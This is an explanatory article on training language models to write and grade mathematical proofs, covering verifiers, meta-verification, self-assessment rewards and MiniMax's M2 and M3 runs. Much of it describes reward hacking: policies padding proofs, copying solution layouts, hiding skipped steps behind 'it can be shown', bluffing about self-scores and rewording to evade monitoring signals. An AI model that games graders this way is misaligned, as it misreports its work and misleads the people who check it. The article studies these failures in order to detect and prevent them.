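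| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with a search over many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

The last row is the most impressive, but on IMO-ProofBench the search used about 22 times as many tokens per problem as a single attempt. The result shows how much extra computation helps and provides little evidence about the reward.

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 0.5 points, well within the 2.9-point uncertainty the paper gives for the imitation-trained model. On ProofBench, imitation added 13.8 points and reinforcement learning another 11.6.

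Partial credit may help explain the difference between the two benchmarks. The training marks came from schemes in ProofBench's format and instructions adapted from ProofBench's, so the policy may have become better at earning points under that kind of scheme. The difference may also come from IMO-ProofBench's guideline, which has only one low grade for partial progress, so a proof that improves from 2 to 5 on a detailed scheme might still get a 1. The first explanation would make the gain less impressive and the second would make it more impressive, but the study can't distinguish them.

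IMO-AnswerBench provides better evidence that the model improved at mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 10 points, although the training used proof problems and no answer-only questions. Writing that pleases a grader wouldn't help much there. But some of the gain could come from the model finishing more of its answers, since reinforcement learning also shortened its outputs.

### Checking the proofs by hand

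Both proof scores depend on Gemini 3 Pro's marks. Luong and colleagues, who built IMO-ProofBench, relied on human experts for all their main results because they didn't consider automatic graders a full substitute. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the training schemes and set the standard for choosing the small grader. If Gemini 3 Pro tends to overrate some kind of argument, that could have affected both the reward and the final score.

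Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator from their own team check proofs of 14 problems, including all six from the 2025 IMO, for reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. For example, QED-Nano's proof of the USAMO 2025 problem about the digits of n^k was correct and easy to verify.

In the smaller disagreements, the grading was always too generous. For QED-Nano without the search, the evaluator's notes describe Gemini's mark, or the scheme behind it, as too generous on six of the 14 problems and never as too harsh. All six proofs were flawed. The evaluator gave five of them 0. The sixth, which missed some of the solutions, got 4 from the evaluator and 6 from Gemini. In two cases the scheme was at fault. The scheme for problem 6 of the IMO offered a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which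 the evaluator considered far too trivial to deserve it. These errors are small, but they raise the marks of weak proofs and not of complete ones.

Gemini and the evaluator disagreed by a large margin only on problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, about two intersecting circles. QED-Nano with the search produced a long coordinate calculation, which Gemini gave 7 and the evaluator gave 0. The proof used the letter D for a point, then for a constant, and then treated D² as equal to the same constant. A later formula was wrong, and the proof skipped major calculations, describing one of them as straightforward but lengthy. Without the search, the model's proof had only minor slips, and the evaluator gave it 6.

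Qu and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar calculations on the same problem. But if a grader gives such a proof a 7, GRPO reinforces it whether or not the policy was trying to mislead anyone.

Long calculations are also hard for people to check. On another geometry problem, the evaluator called the proof long and inelegant and trusted Gemini's verdict that it was correct, so at least one of the agreements between the evaluator and Gemini isn't independent. The evaluator also compared the proofs with Gemini's marks, whereas the training rewards came from GPT-OSS-20B. If the model learned a habit that fooled only this smaller grader, its benchmark score would be disappointing and the cause might not be clear.

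Even if every reported score is right, the experiment gives little evidence about whether partial credit helps on the hardest problems, where right-or-wrong grades leave every attempt at 0. Qu and colleagues removed the problems that the base model had never solved, and in nearly all the remaining groups of 16 attempts, at least one succeeded. If success meant a complete or nearly complete proof, right-or-wrong grades would have separated those attempts too. Qu and colleagues didn't train a second model on right-or-wrong grades for the same problems, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks between 0 and 7.

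## Training a verifier when there is no reference solution

The marking schemes used to train QED-Nano came from problems with known solutions. To train a policy on problems without known solutions, developers need a grader that can judge a proof given only the problem. General-purpose models do this badly. On ProofBench, for example, o3 gave generous marks to polished but wrong proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a *verifier*, a grader that lists the errors it finds before giving a score. They argue that a model can learn to do this because people can find mistakes in a proof without having seen a correct one.

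### Learning the experts' scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. They had an existing DeepSeek model write the proofs and revise them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. A proof that relies on a result from a published paper can't get a 1 unless it also proves that result. The number of proofs the experts scored isn't public.

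The verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. Its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

and it got nothing if its answer lacked the required parts. If an expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave 0 earned 1, a verifier that gave 0.5 earned 0.5, and a verifier that gave 1 earned nothing.

This reward depends only on the number at the end of the analysis. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gave it 0. A verifier that overlooks the division, objects to a valid induction and gives 0 gets the full reward. If experts gave 0 to 70% of the training proofs, a verifier could average a reward of at least 0.7 without reading closely, by giving every proof 0 and making up a reason.

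### Checking the errors a verifier reports

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts rate some of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained another model to predict the ratings. This *meta-verification* checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's old reward by the predicted rating. In the example, the verifier that invented a flaw in the induction now gets 0. If it had also reported the division, it would get 0.5.

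On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had trained on ratings from the same model, so it may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Meta-verification made the list of errors more trustworthy, which helps when a policy uses the list to revise its proof, but it didn't make the scores a better reward for proofs.

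The meta-verifier is deliberately instructed to ignore missed errors, so it must treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable even if the proof is obviously wrong. The expert's score is supposed to penalize these misses, and it does for a proof worth 0, where a verifier that gives 1 earns nothing. But for a proof worth 0.5, a verifier that overlooks the gap and gives 1 still earns 0.5, while one that gives the correct score but describes a gap that doesn't exist earns 0. A verifier with less than an even chance of correctly identifying a suspected gap therefore does better by calling the proof complete, which slightly encourages leniency on nearly finished proofs.

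### Rewarding a policy for grading itself

Next, Shao and colleagues trained the policy, using the verifier's scores as the reward. Before this training, the policy tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. So they had it follow every proof with an analysis and a score for its own work, under the same rules as the verifier. They call this *self-verification*. The reward is

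0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score and q is the meta-verification rating of the policy's analysis. The table works out the main cases.

| Proof | Policy's own verdict | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (s = 1) | Sound | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Has gaps (s = 0.5) | Has gaps, correctly described | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
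| Has gaps (s = 0.5) | Sound, and the analysis passes review | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Has gaps (s = 0.5) | Sound, and the analysis fails review | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fatally flawed (s = 0) | Fatally flawed, correctly described | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (s = 0) | Sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row should be rare. Under the published instructions, an analysis that reports no errors can have its rating halved for inaccurate wording but can't fail completely. The policy therefore usually loses only about 0.12 for calling a proof with gaps perfect. Its instructions are sterner, warning that it can't cheat and that "we will know" if it does.

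The incentive is better for a proof that is either sound or fatally flawed. Suppose the policy assigns probability p to the proof being sound. Its expected reward is p if it claims success, and 0.24 + 0.52p if it gives itself 0 and correctly names the weak step. Claiming success is therefore the better choice only when p is more than one half. Without the second part of the reward, claiming success would carry no penalty. In the 2025 study by Petrov and colleagues, models almost always claimed success.

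GRPO can turn this small bonus into a large advantage. If a group has three bluffs and one admitted failure, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.24, and the admitted failure gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a complete proof would get in its place. But if one of the bluffs were a complete proof, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0.24 and 1, and the admitted failure's advantage would be −0.17. The credit for honesty therefore has the most effect on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

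On those problems, the credit doesn't depend on how far the policy got. In the example about p² − 1, DeepSeek's scale gives 0 to both answer B, the admitted half-proof, and answer C, the bluff. If the policy scores its own answers as 0 for B and 1 for C, B earns 0.24 and C earns nothing, so training favours the better answer. However, an answer consisting only of "I could not find a proof" and a self-score of 0 would presumably earn 0.24 too. If the policy learned to admit failure every time, all the rewards in a group would be 0.24, and the policy would have no incentive to prove half of the result before giving up.

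The self-assessment part also rewards agreement with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives a proof a score of 1, the policy gets a reward of 1.00 if it also calls the proof sound, but 0.76 if it notices the error and gives itself 0. The more often the verifier misses a certain kind of error, the more the policy learns not to mention it.

I still think the 0.24 is worth awarding, because people can use an honest failure and the policy can revise it, while a bluff wastes the time of whoever checks it. But it rewards accurate reporting, so a developer who also wants to reward progress has to do that separately. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the self-assessment part, so its effect on the final proofs is unknown.

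### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the policy improves, its mistakes get harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. At first, people labelled these proofs with the help of several analyses by the verifier. Shao and colleagues then automated the work, on the grounds that checking a reported error is easier than finding one:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
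2. For each analysis that reports errors, the model runs several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a genuine error, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a human expert or gets thrown away.

Suppose the verifier analyses a proof eight times, three of the analyses give it 0 because a lemma is circular, and the procedure requires two valid ones. If the meta-verifications confirm at least two of the three, the label is 0. If only one analysis had noticed the circular lemma, the proof would go to an expert or be discarded. (These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones aren't public.)

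This is pessimistic aggregation, which takes the lowest of several scores, with meta-verifications meant to filter out runs that report a nonexistent error. If every run misses a real error, the meta-verifications don't help, so the proof gets a label of 1 and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a sound proof.

The verifier and the policy may well have the same blind spots. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and started the policy from its parameters. The next verifier then started from a model that combined both skills. In the last two rounds, they replaced all human labels with automatic ones. They report that the automatic labels matched expert judgment well in quality checks, but they give no figures.

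### Which results experts marked

Mathematical experts marked the proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2's main results. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 IMO. It solved 4 of 6 at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. On IMO-ProofBench, it beat the gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think on the basic problems and came close on the advanced ones. But DeepSeek's own experts marked its proofs on that benchmark, while the other models' scores came from Luong and colleagues, so the two sets of markers may have differed in strictness.

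The contest results also required a lot of computation. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with 8 analyses, preferably ones that reported errors, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real errors in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier works on contest problems when it can analyse a proof many times. It is weaker evidence about a single analysis, which is closer to what a training reward uses.

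The model's own verifier scored two other comparisons:

- On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject. It had trained to satisfy this verifier and the other two hadn't, so the comparison favours it.
- On 31 IMO Shortlist problems, its proofs improved as it revised them up to seven times, and the proofs it rated highest scored well above its average. Since training had rewarded the policy for predicting the verifier's score, this shows that the policy learned to do so, but not that either of them was right.

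### Labels from other models and from Lean

Other groups have looked for cheaper labels. In *ProofVerifier* (earlier called Proof-RM), Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 20,904 training examples, each with a question, a proof and a check of whether the proof is correct. To get a wide variety of mistakes, they had four language models write proofs in several ways, such as starting from scratch, rewording a correct proof, or filling in key steps that the researchers had removed from an official solution. The last method produces proofs that look like official solutions but often have a subtle gap.

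Three language models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People checked a sample from each *slice*, meaning the proofs with the same source, method and model. Yang and colleagues discarded the whole slice if the human and model verdicts agreed less often than a threshold, which rose from 75% in the first round of checks to 90% in the third. They discarded 12 of the 30 slices checked. Five unanimous verdicts were therefore not reliable enough in 40% of the slices, which is a reason for caution about labelling proofs without human checks.

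In the slices that passed, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time. The checks took less than 100 hours, but Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling every proof by hand would take at least 1,200. (At their assumed rate of 50 hours per thousand proofs, it would be closer to 1,050.) The project also relied on people for the official solutions and for some student proofs marked by two coaches.

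Keeping only unanimous verdicts also removes the proofs that are hardest to judge. On 238 human-labelled proofs, which included hard ones, training raised the smallest verifier's accuracy from 71.6% to 76.8% and the largest's from 72.5% to 82.4%. Most of the flawed proofs in this set had incomplete logic, and the smallest verifier rejected only 56.8% of these incomplete proofs, up from 42.7% before training. This verifier gives no partial credit, so an incomplete proof that it accepts gets the same reward as a complete one.

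In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label proof steps without human annotation. A language model writes a proof in ordinary prose and pairs each step with a version in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof. Steps before the first one that Lean rejects count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model tries to screen out cases where only the Lean code was wrong. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The trained verifier reads only the prose.

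The labels seem reliable for correct proofs but not for incorrect ones. When Claude Opus 5 checked a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed every proof in which the first failure seemed to come from the Lean code. In the two largest categories that remained, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject sound steps.

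Training still raised a small model's balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench from 53.8% to 66.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on fully correct proofs and accuracy on the rest, so guessing scores 50%. The same model reached 57.0% after equal training on PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled steps. PRM800K's solutions have a final answer to check, so the difference may come more from the type of problem than from who labelled the steps. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% with no special training. The method also needs existing Lean theorem statements, and most of those used are about algebra, inequalities and number theory.

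### Rewarding the right reasons

Yang and colleagues rewarded their verifier only for the final verdict, and this made training unstable. A verifier can be right about half the time by guessing. Early in training, theirs tended to accept proofs, which takes few words. The standard form of GRPO gives each word of a short answer more weight, so the verifier drifted towards almost empty analyses while its average reward still looked good. Giving every word equal weight produced long, repetitive analyses. They ended up mixing the two weightings and had another model cancel the reward for garbled analyses. That model checks only whether the writing is coherent, so a fluent analysis with invented errors can still receive the full reward.

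LeanPRM's step labels allow a more demanding reward that gives 70% of the weight to the steps and 30% to the verdict. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it flags. If a six-step proof goes wrong at step 5, a verifier that flags only step 6 scores 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65, while one that flags all six scores 0.3. This rewards a verifier for finding where a proof goes wrong, which a grader needs in order to give partial credit. However, the location of the error doesn't settle how much credit to give, because the four correct steps may be most of the solution or only routine preparation.

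For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level training write about 2,000 annotations of proofs, each describing the proof's errors and identifying the first fatal one. During training, a language model compared the verifier's analysis with the expert's. It gave 1 for a full match, 0.75 for finding the main error but missing smaller ones, 0.5 for the right verdict with poor reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict. Comparing two analyses is much easier than judging a proof, and the language model's ratings agreed with human ratings 96.7% of the time.

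This reward only partly closes the loophole, because a verifier that rejects a flawed proof for an invented reason still gets 0.5, whereas DeepSeek's reward would give it 0. But it does discourage vague rejections. If a verifier thinks a proof is probably flawed but can't find the error, rejecting it has a higher expected reward than accepting it only when the chance of a flaw is above two thirds.

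Kong and colleagues tested each part of their method on 94 proofs held back from training. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, except the third, which replaces the reward used in the second.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
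| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight runs, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding good reasons improved the verdicts on fewer than five proofs, so the gain may not be real. At DeepSeek, it left the accuracy of the scores unchanged. The extra annotations made the verifier too harsh, because Kong and colleagues had chosen proofs that were hard to judge and most of them were flawed. To balance the data, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 that stronger models such as GPT-5.5 accepted. Adding these had the largest effect on how the verifier judged valid proofs, so much of what it learned about sound proofs came from other language models.

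Requiring all eight runs to accept led the verifier to reject few additional valid proofs. 79.4% of valid proofs passed all eight runs, compared with the roughly 19% expected if the runs had been independent. The verifier evidently gives nearly the same verdict on a valid proof every time, and its occasional rejections of invalid proofs are worth heeding.

On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones, both lower than the trained verifier's rates. But the verifier may have seen some of the same problems in training, with different proofs. It also gets a reference solution for each problem, which may account for part of its lead. The experts who wrote the annotations could often consult an official solution too, but neither they nor the verifier would have one for an unsolved problem.

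## How a policy learns to please the grader, and how to prevent it

The accuracy figures for graders in the previous sections come from fixed sets of proofs. In training, the proofs change as the policy learns, so a grader that rarely errs on the policy's early proofs may err often on its later ones. MiniMax ran into this problem while training its M2 models to write proofs, and in June 2026 it published an account of the failure and the method it used for the next generation, M3.

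### What went wrong in the M2 run

In the M2 run, a single language model graded every proof against a marking scheme. The scores rose for several hundred training steps, and the run looked healthy. MiniMax then compared the training grader with an independent one, both scoring from 0 to 1. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 from the training grader but at most 0.3 from the independent one rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training.

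The average visible proof grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the hidden reasoning before it also grew. Headings such as "Step 1" and "Verification" came to appear in 70% to 80% of the answers. The share of answers that opened with "To prove" or "To solve" fell from about 80% to 10%, and by the end 90% opened with "We are given".

The 8% rate leaves out a lot of leniency, because it doesn't count a proof that gets 1.0 from the training grader and 0.5 from the independent one. MiniMax also took 30 proofs with a perfect training score from steps 200 to 250 and had an independent judge mark them again. The judge marked 5 correct, 15 partly correct and 10 wrong, with an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.99 in training. Training had therefore reinforced these proofs as strongly as it could, although most deserved partial credit or none.

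Qu and colleagues found no clear hacking in QED-Nano, although they also relied on a single grader. Their run lasted 150 steps, which may have been too short for the same drift to appear, though steps in the two runs may not be comparable.

### Four habits that raised the score

MiniMax sorted the policy's new behaviors into four patterns. The fragments below are from invented attempts to prove that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3, the problem from the section on marking schemes.

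Longer proofs mention more of the items in a marking scheme, and they make a missing step harder to notice:

> The value of p² − 1 is 24 for p = 5, 48 for p = 7, and 120 for p = 11. The claim is that p² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 24. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, this is equivalent to both of them dividing p² − 1. We examine these conditions in turn.

This restates the claim twice, checks three cases and proves nothing.

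The policy also copied the layout of a model solution:

> We are given a prime p > 3. Step 1: Factor p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1). Step 2: Apply divisibility to both factors. Verification: for p = 5 the result is 24, as required. Final answer: the statement holds.

In one example from the M2 run, the problem asked about tiles of a shape shown in a figure, but the figure was missing from the training data. The policy assumed the shape was a 2-by-2 square, partly because that gave neatly different answers to the problem's two questions. It wrote its solution in numbered steps. Step 2 had a heading but no argument, yet the training grader gave the solution full marks. Nobody could have solved the problem as stated, so keeping it in the training set rewarded guessing.

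The third habit was to replace the hard step with a phrase:

> Since p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, one of them is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides their product. After simplification, it can be shown that 3 divides it too. Hence 24 divides p² − 1.

Every sentence in this fragment is true, so a grader that looks for false statements finds none. The fragment deserves 3 out of 7 under the careful scheme from the earlier section. A grader that accepts "it can be shown" gives it 7, so the policy gains no reward by learning the missing step.

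Finally, the policy adapted to the taste of its one grader:

> The window p − 1, p, p + 1 carries a residue invariant modulo 24. No obstruction survives, so the divisibility is forced.

One grader might accept a passage because it associates "invariant" and "obstruction" with expert writing, while another would require the passage to specify the invariant. MiniMax considers this the most harmful of the four patterns, because the score can rise a lot while the mathematics stays the same or gets worse. It is also the hardest to recognise from a single proof, since it depends on what the particular grader rewards.

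### The independent judge also made mistakes

MiniMax published four proofs that got a perfect score in training but between 0.05 and 0.1 from the independent judge. The judge worked from a prompt, so it was apparently another language model. In two of the four proofs, its decisive objection is false.

In one proof, for a 2010 IMO problem about moving coins between six boxes, the policy correctly concluded that a certain huge number of coins is reachable. The judge wrongly claimed that this is impossible because the moves preserve a weighted total of the coins modulo 2011, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on. One legal move takes a coin from the first box and adds two to the second, which raises the total by 3. The mistake is more surprising because MiniMax reports that the judge had the reference solution. MiniMax repeats the judge's conclusion in its own commentary.

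The other proof claims that no odd square greater than 1 has the form (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with x and y greater than 1. The judge rejected this claim by stating that 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but that expression equals 8. The claim is still false, because 225 = (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

Neither proof deserved full marks, because both assert their central step without an argument. The judge was right to mark them down, but its main reason was made up, so its count of 10 wrong proofs out of 30 may be too high. The rise from 2.9% to 8.0% is better evidence than either number alone. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of training on weighted criteria, explains why. It grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from a different model family. A constant bias in either grader shifts its whole curve by the same amount, so only a widening gap suggests hacking. But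 this argument assumes that the graders' biases stay fixed as the writing changes. An independent judge biased against long, templated proofs would also widen the gap.

### Nine warning signals

After the M2 run, MiniMax built a dashboard of nine signals to watch during training. MiniMax mostly gives only the signals' names, so what each would catch is partly a matter of interpretation.

| Signal | What it would catch |
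|---|---|
| Gap between training and evaluation scores | Gains that don't carry over to other problems |
| Scores bunched into two unusual peaks | A recipe that earns nearly full marks whenever it works, with little in between |
| Length of proofs and hidden reasoning | Padding |
| Score difference between proof and non-proof problems | Proof scores that rise while scores on other problems don't |
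| Share of answers with the same headings | Copied layout |
| Share of answers with the same opening | Drift towards one grader's taste |
| Frequency of "Wait" in the hidden reasoning | A change in how often the policy stops to correct itself |
| Phrases such as "it can be shown" | Skipped steps |
| Combined hacking score | Several small drifts that look harmless separately |

Most of these checks need only a program that counts words or compares scores, so they take almost no compute. They work best when they are not part of the reward. If a developer deducted points for "it can be shown", the policy could switch to "one readily checks" and keep omitting steps without being detected.

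The gap between training and evaluation scores may not reveal that a policy has learned to please its judge. One dashboard panel described in the paper shows the score on private problems under the same judge as in training, so such a policy will raise both scores. A developer needs a second grader to distinguish this from real improvement.

MiniMax also chose the signals after it knew how the M2 run had failed, so they would have caught that run, but a new policy could find a loophole that none of them measures. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general approach, in which a language model read training logs containing only the step, question, answer and score, and looked for the point at which hacking began. According to a later review, the model flagged all six runs in which hacking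 had occurred.

### When a grader's errors are tolerable

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that grade answers for training. They conclude that the damage from these errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

Suppose a grader only accepts or rejects, and its mistakes are random. It accepts a fraction a of flawed answers and rejects a fraction b of sound ones. A sound answer then earns 1 − b on average and a flawed one earns a, so the difference between them is

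J = 1 − a − b

A perfect grader has a J of 1. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, J is 0.5. Sound answers still get higher rewards on average than unsound ones, so the policy learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. When J is 0, the policy learns nothing, and when J is below 0, it learns to give wrong answers.

Policies can learn despite a lot of random error in the reward. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward was wrong for 40% of the mathematics questions, so J was only 0.2. One model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model in the same experiment collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

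False positives also seem to lower the final score more than false negatives do at the same J. In a code-writing experiment by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 with accurate rewards. With a J of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. This is modest evidence for using a grader that errs on the strict side.

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and planted a fault in the grader. In one run, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In another run, the word was "python". The model learned to write Python-like code,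 which it couldn't run, and make up the result. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The policy can put "Certainly" in front of a correct calculation, whereas "python" came with a way of writing that replaced the calculation. In proofs, "We are given" and numbered headings resemble "Certainly" because the policy can add them to a good proof. "It can be shown" is closer to "python" because the policy uses it instead of the hard step. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a developer should worry more about skipped steps than about headings.

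The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. In a third run, the grader accepted answers close to the right value, and by about step 50 it accepted almost everything the model wrote. A developer who measured the grader before training would have missed this.

A policy can't learn to exploit a grader's fault if its answers never trigger that fault. Wang and colleagues added a bonus to a grader's scores for one planted feature at a time, such as certain words, a certain layout or self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, which used instruction-following and health questions, the policy began exploiting the bonus between training steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, probably because the feature was too rare in its answers for training to pick up. The policy began exploiting the bonus sooner when the feature already tended to appear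 in good answers. Numbered steps and long explanations often appear in good proofs, which might be why the M2 policy picked them up.

These experiments used tasks much simpler than proofs, and the formula for J covers only accept-or-reject rewards, but the same distinction applies to partial credit. If a grader randomly gives a 4 to a proof worth 3, the policy can't learn to cause that error. But if the grader gives an extra point whenever a proof states a lemma confidently, the policy can earn that point on every problem.

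### The reward for M3

For M3, MiniMax made it a priority to avoid false positives, even if the grader then rejected more sound proofs. Every proof goes through four stages before it gets a score:

1. Fixed rules give 0 to empty proofs, unfinished reasoning, repetitive boilerplate and proofs over a length limit, without calling a grader.
2. A strong outside model rewrites the proof into a common format, removing stock openings, step headings and verification sections.
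3. Three graders mark the proof in parallel. Two have a marking scheme, and the third has none and looks for errors directly. The three configurations use two different models.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

The training method, a variant of GRPO, then skips any group of attempts whose scores are too close together.

The stages match the four habits, some more loosely than others. The length limit stops extreme padding, but the four printed examples from M2 are 4,700 to 6,900 characters long, well below the 10,000 that proofs averaged late in the run. A limit that allowed long but legitimate proofs would probably have let all four through.

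Rewriting the proof should work well against headings and openings, but a strong model may repair the proof as it rewrites it. If it turns "it can be shown that 3 divides the product" into a short valid argument, the policy gets credit for a step it never wrote. MiniMax had the same problem when using graders to search for proofs. It now instructs the grader to separate what the proof contains from what the grader worked out itself, and reports that this brought some of its largest gains.

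A faithful rewrite keeps phrases like "it can be shown", so only the graders can catch the missing step. The grader without a marking scheme is useful here because it has no list of expected items to tick off. The graders' preferences are a harder problem. Using two models makes it less likely that one model's preferences decide the reward, but models share many preferences. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models gave about as much information as two independent graders. Three graders built from two models may therefore add less protection than three independent graders would.

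MiniMax introduced all these measures together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Evidence from other work is also limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models.

### Training M3 to find and repair errors

MiniMax's outside graders take seconds or tens of seconds per proof, which is too slow for checking thousands of proofs of one problem. MiniMax therefore trained a version of M3 to imitate them. This verifier writes an analysis, lists the errors and chooses one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, errors, or fundamentally wrong. Its reward is

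0.7 × (match with the known errors) + 0.3 × (match with the known verdict)

A language model scores the first part, giving half for pointing to the right place and half for describing the right kind of mistake. The second part scores 1 for the right verdict, 0.5 for a neighbouring one and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof has minor gaps, and the verifier points to the right step but misdescribes the gap and chooses the neighbouring verdict, "errors". The verifier gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it chose the right verdict but named an error that doesn't exist, it would get 0.3.

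This discourages guessing on flawed proofs, but the correct list of errors for a sound proof is empty, so a verifier that always reports no errors presumably gets the full reward on sound proofs. MiniMax balanced the four verdicts in the training data to counter such habits. With a quarter of the proofs in each class, always reporting no errors would earn about 0.29 on average.

The "known" errors come from whichever grader gave the proof its lowest score in the earlier training, not from experts. If that grader invented a flaw, as the independent judge did with the coins, the verifier earns its reward by inventing the same one. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made their verifiers better at judging proofs by the usual measures, but not at picking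 solutions with correct final answers. They concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

MiniMax also trained the model to repair proofs. It took the flawed proofs from the earlier training, along with the graders' lists of errors, and had the proof-writing model produce several corrections of each. It graded the corrections with the same four-stage method and trained the model to imitate the successful ones. According to MiniMax's paper, a correction was successful only if the graders found no errors, but according to its technical post, minor gaps were also acceptable. A model that imitates proofs with minor gaps may learn to leave them. The released M3 combines proof writing, checking and repair.

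### Searching for a proof with M3

MiniMax's search method, MaxProof, uses all three skills on one problem. M3 writes 32 proofs, checks each one four times, and keeps the lowest score. In each round, the program picks four of the best proofs that aren't near-copies of each other, and M3 writes two new versions of each. One version fixes the reported errors, and the other tries a different route. The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier if two proofs have perfect scores, since a single perfect score could be a false positive. M3 then compares the top four in pairs, with three votes per comparison, and submits the winner. Each problem takes at most 112 proofs and 448 checks.

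| Contest | One attempt | After search | Best proof found for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 40 |

All the scores are out of 42, and MiniMax names no outside grader for them. It reports that experts reviewed the submitted solutions problem by problem, agreed with the marks, and found every proof given a 7 complete and correct. That review covers the scores after search, but the size of the gain also depends on the single-attempt scores of 27 and 26, which the review didn't check.

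The paper also leaves unclear what the verifier had access to during the search. In the description of the algorithm, the verifier receives only the problem and the proof, but the printed instructions have a slot for a reference solution. If MiniMax filled that slot for the contest problems, the search had help that contestants don't get.

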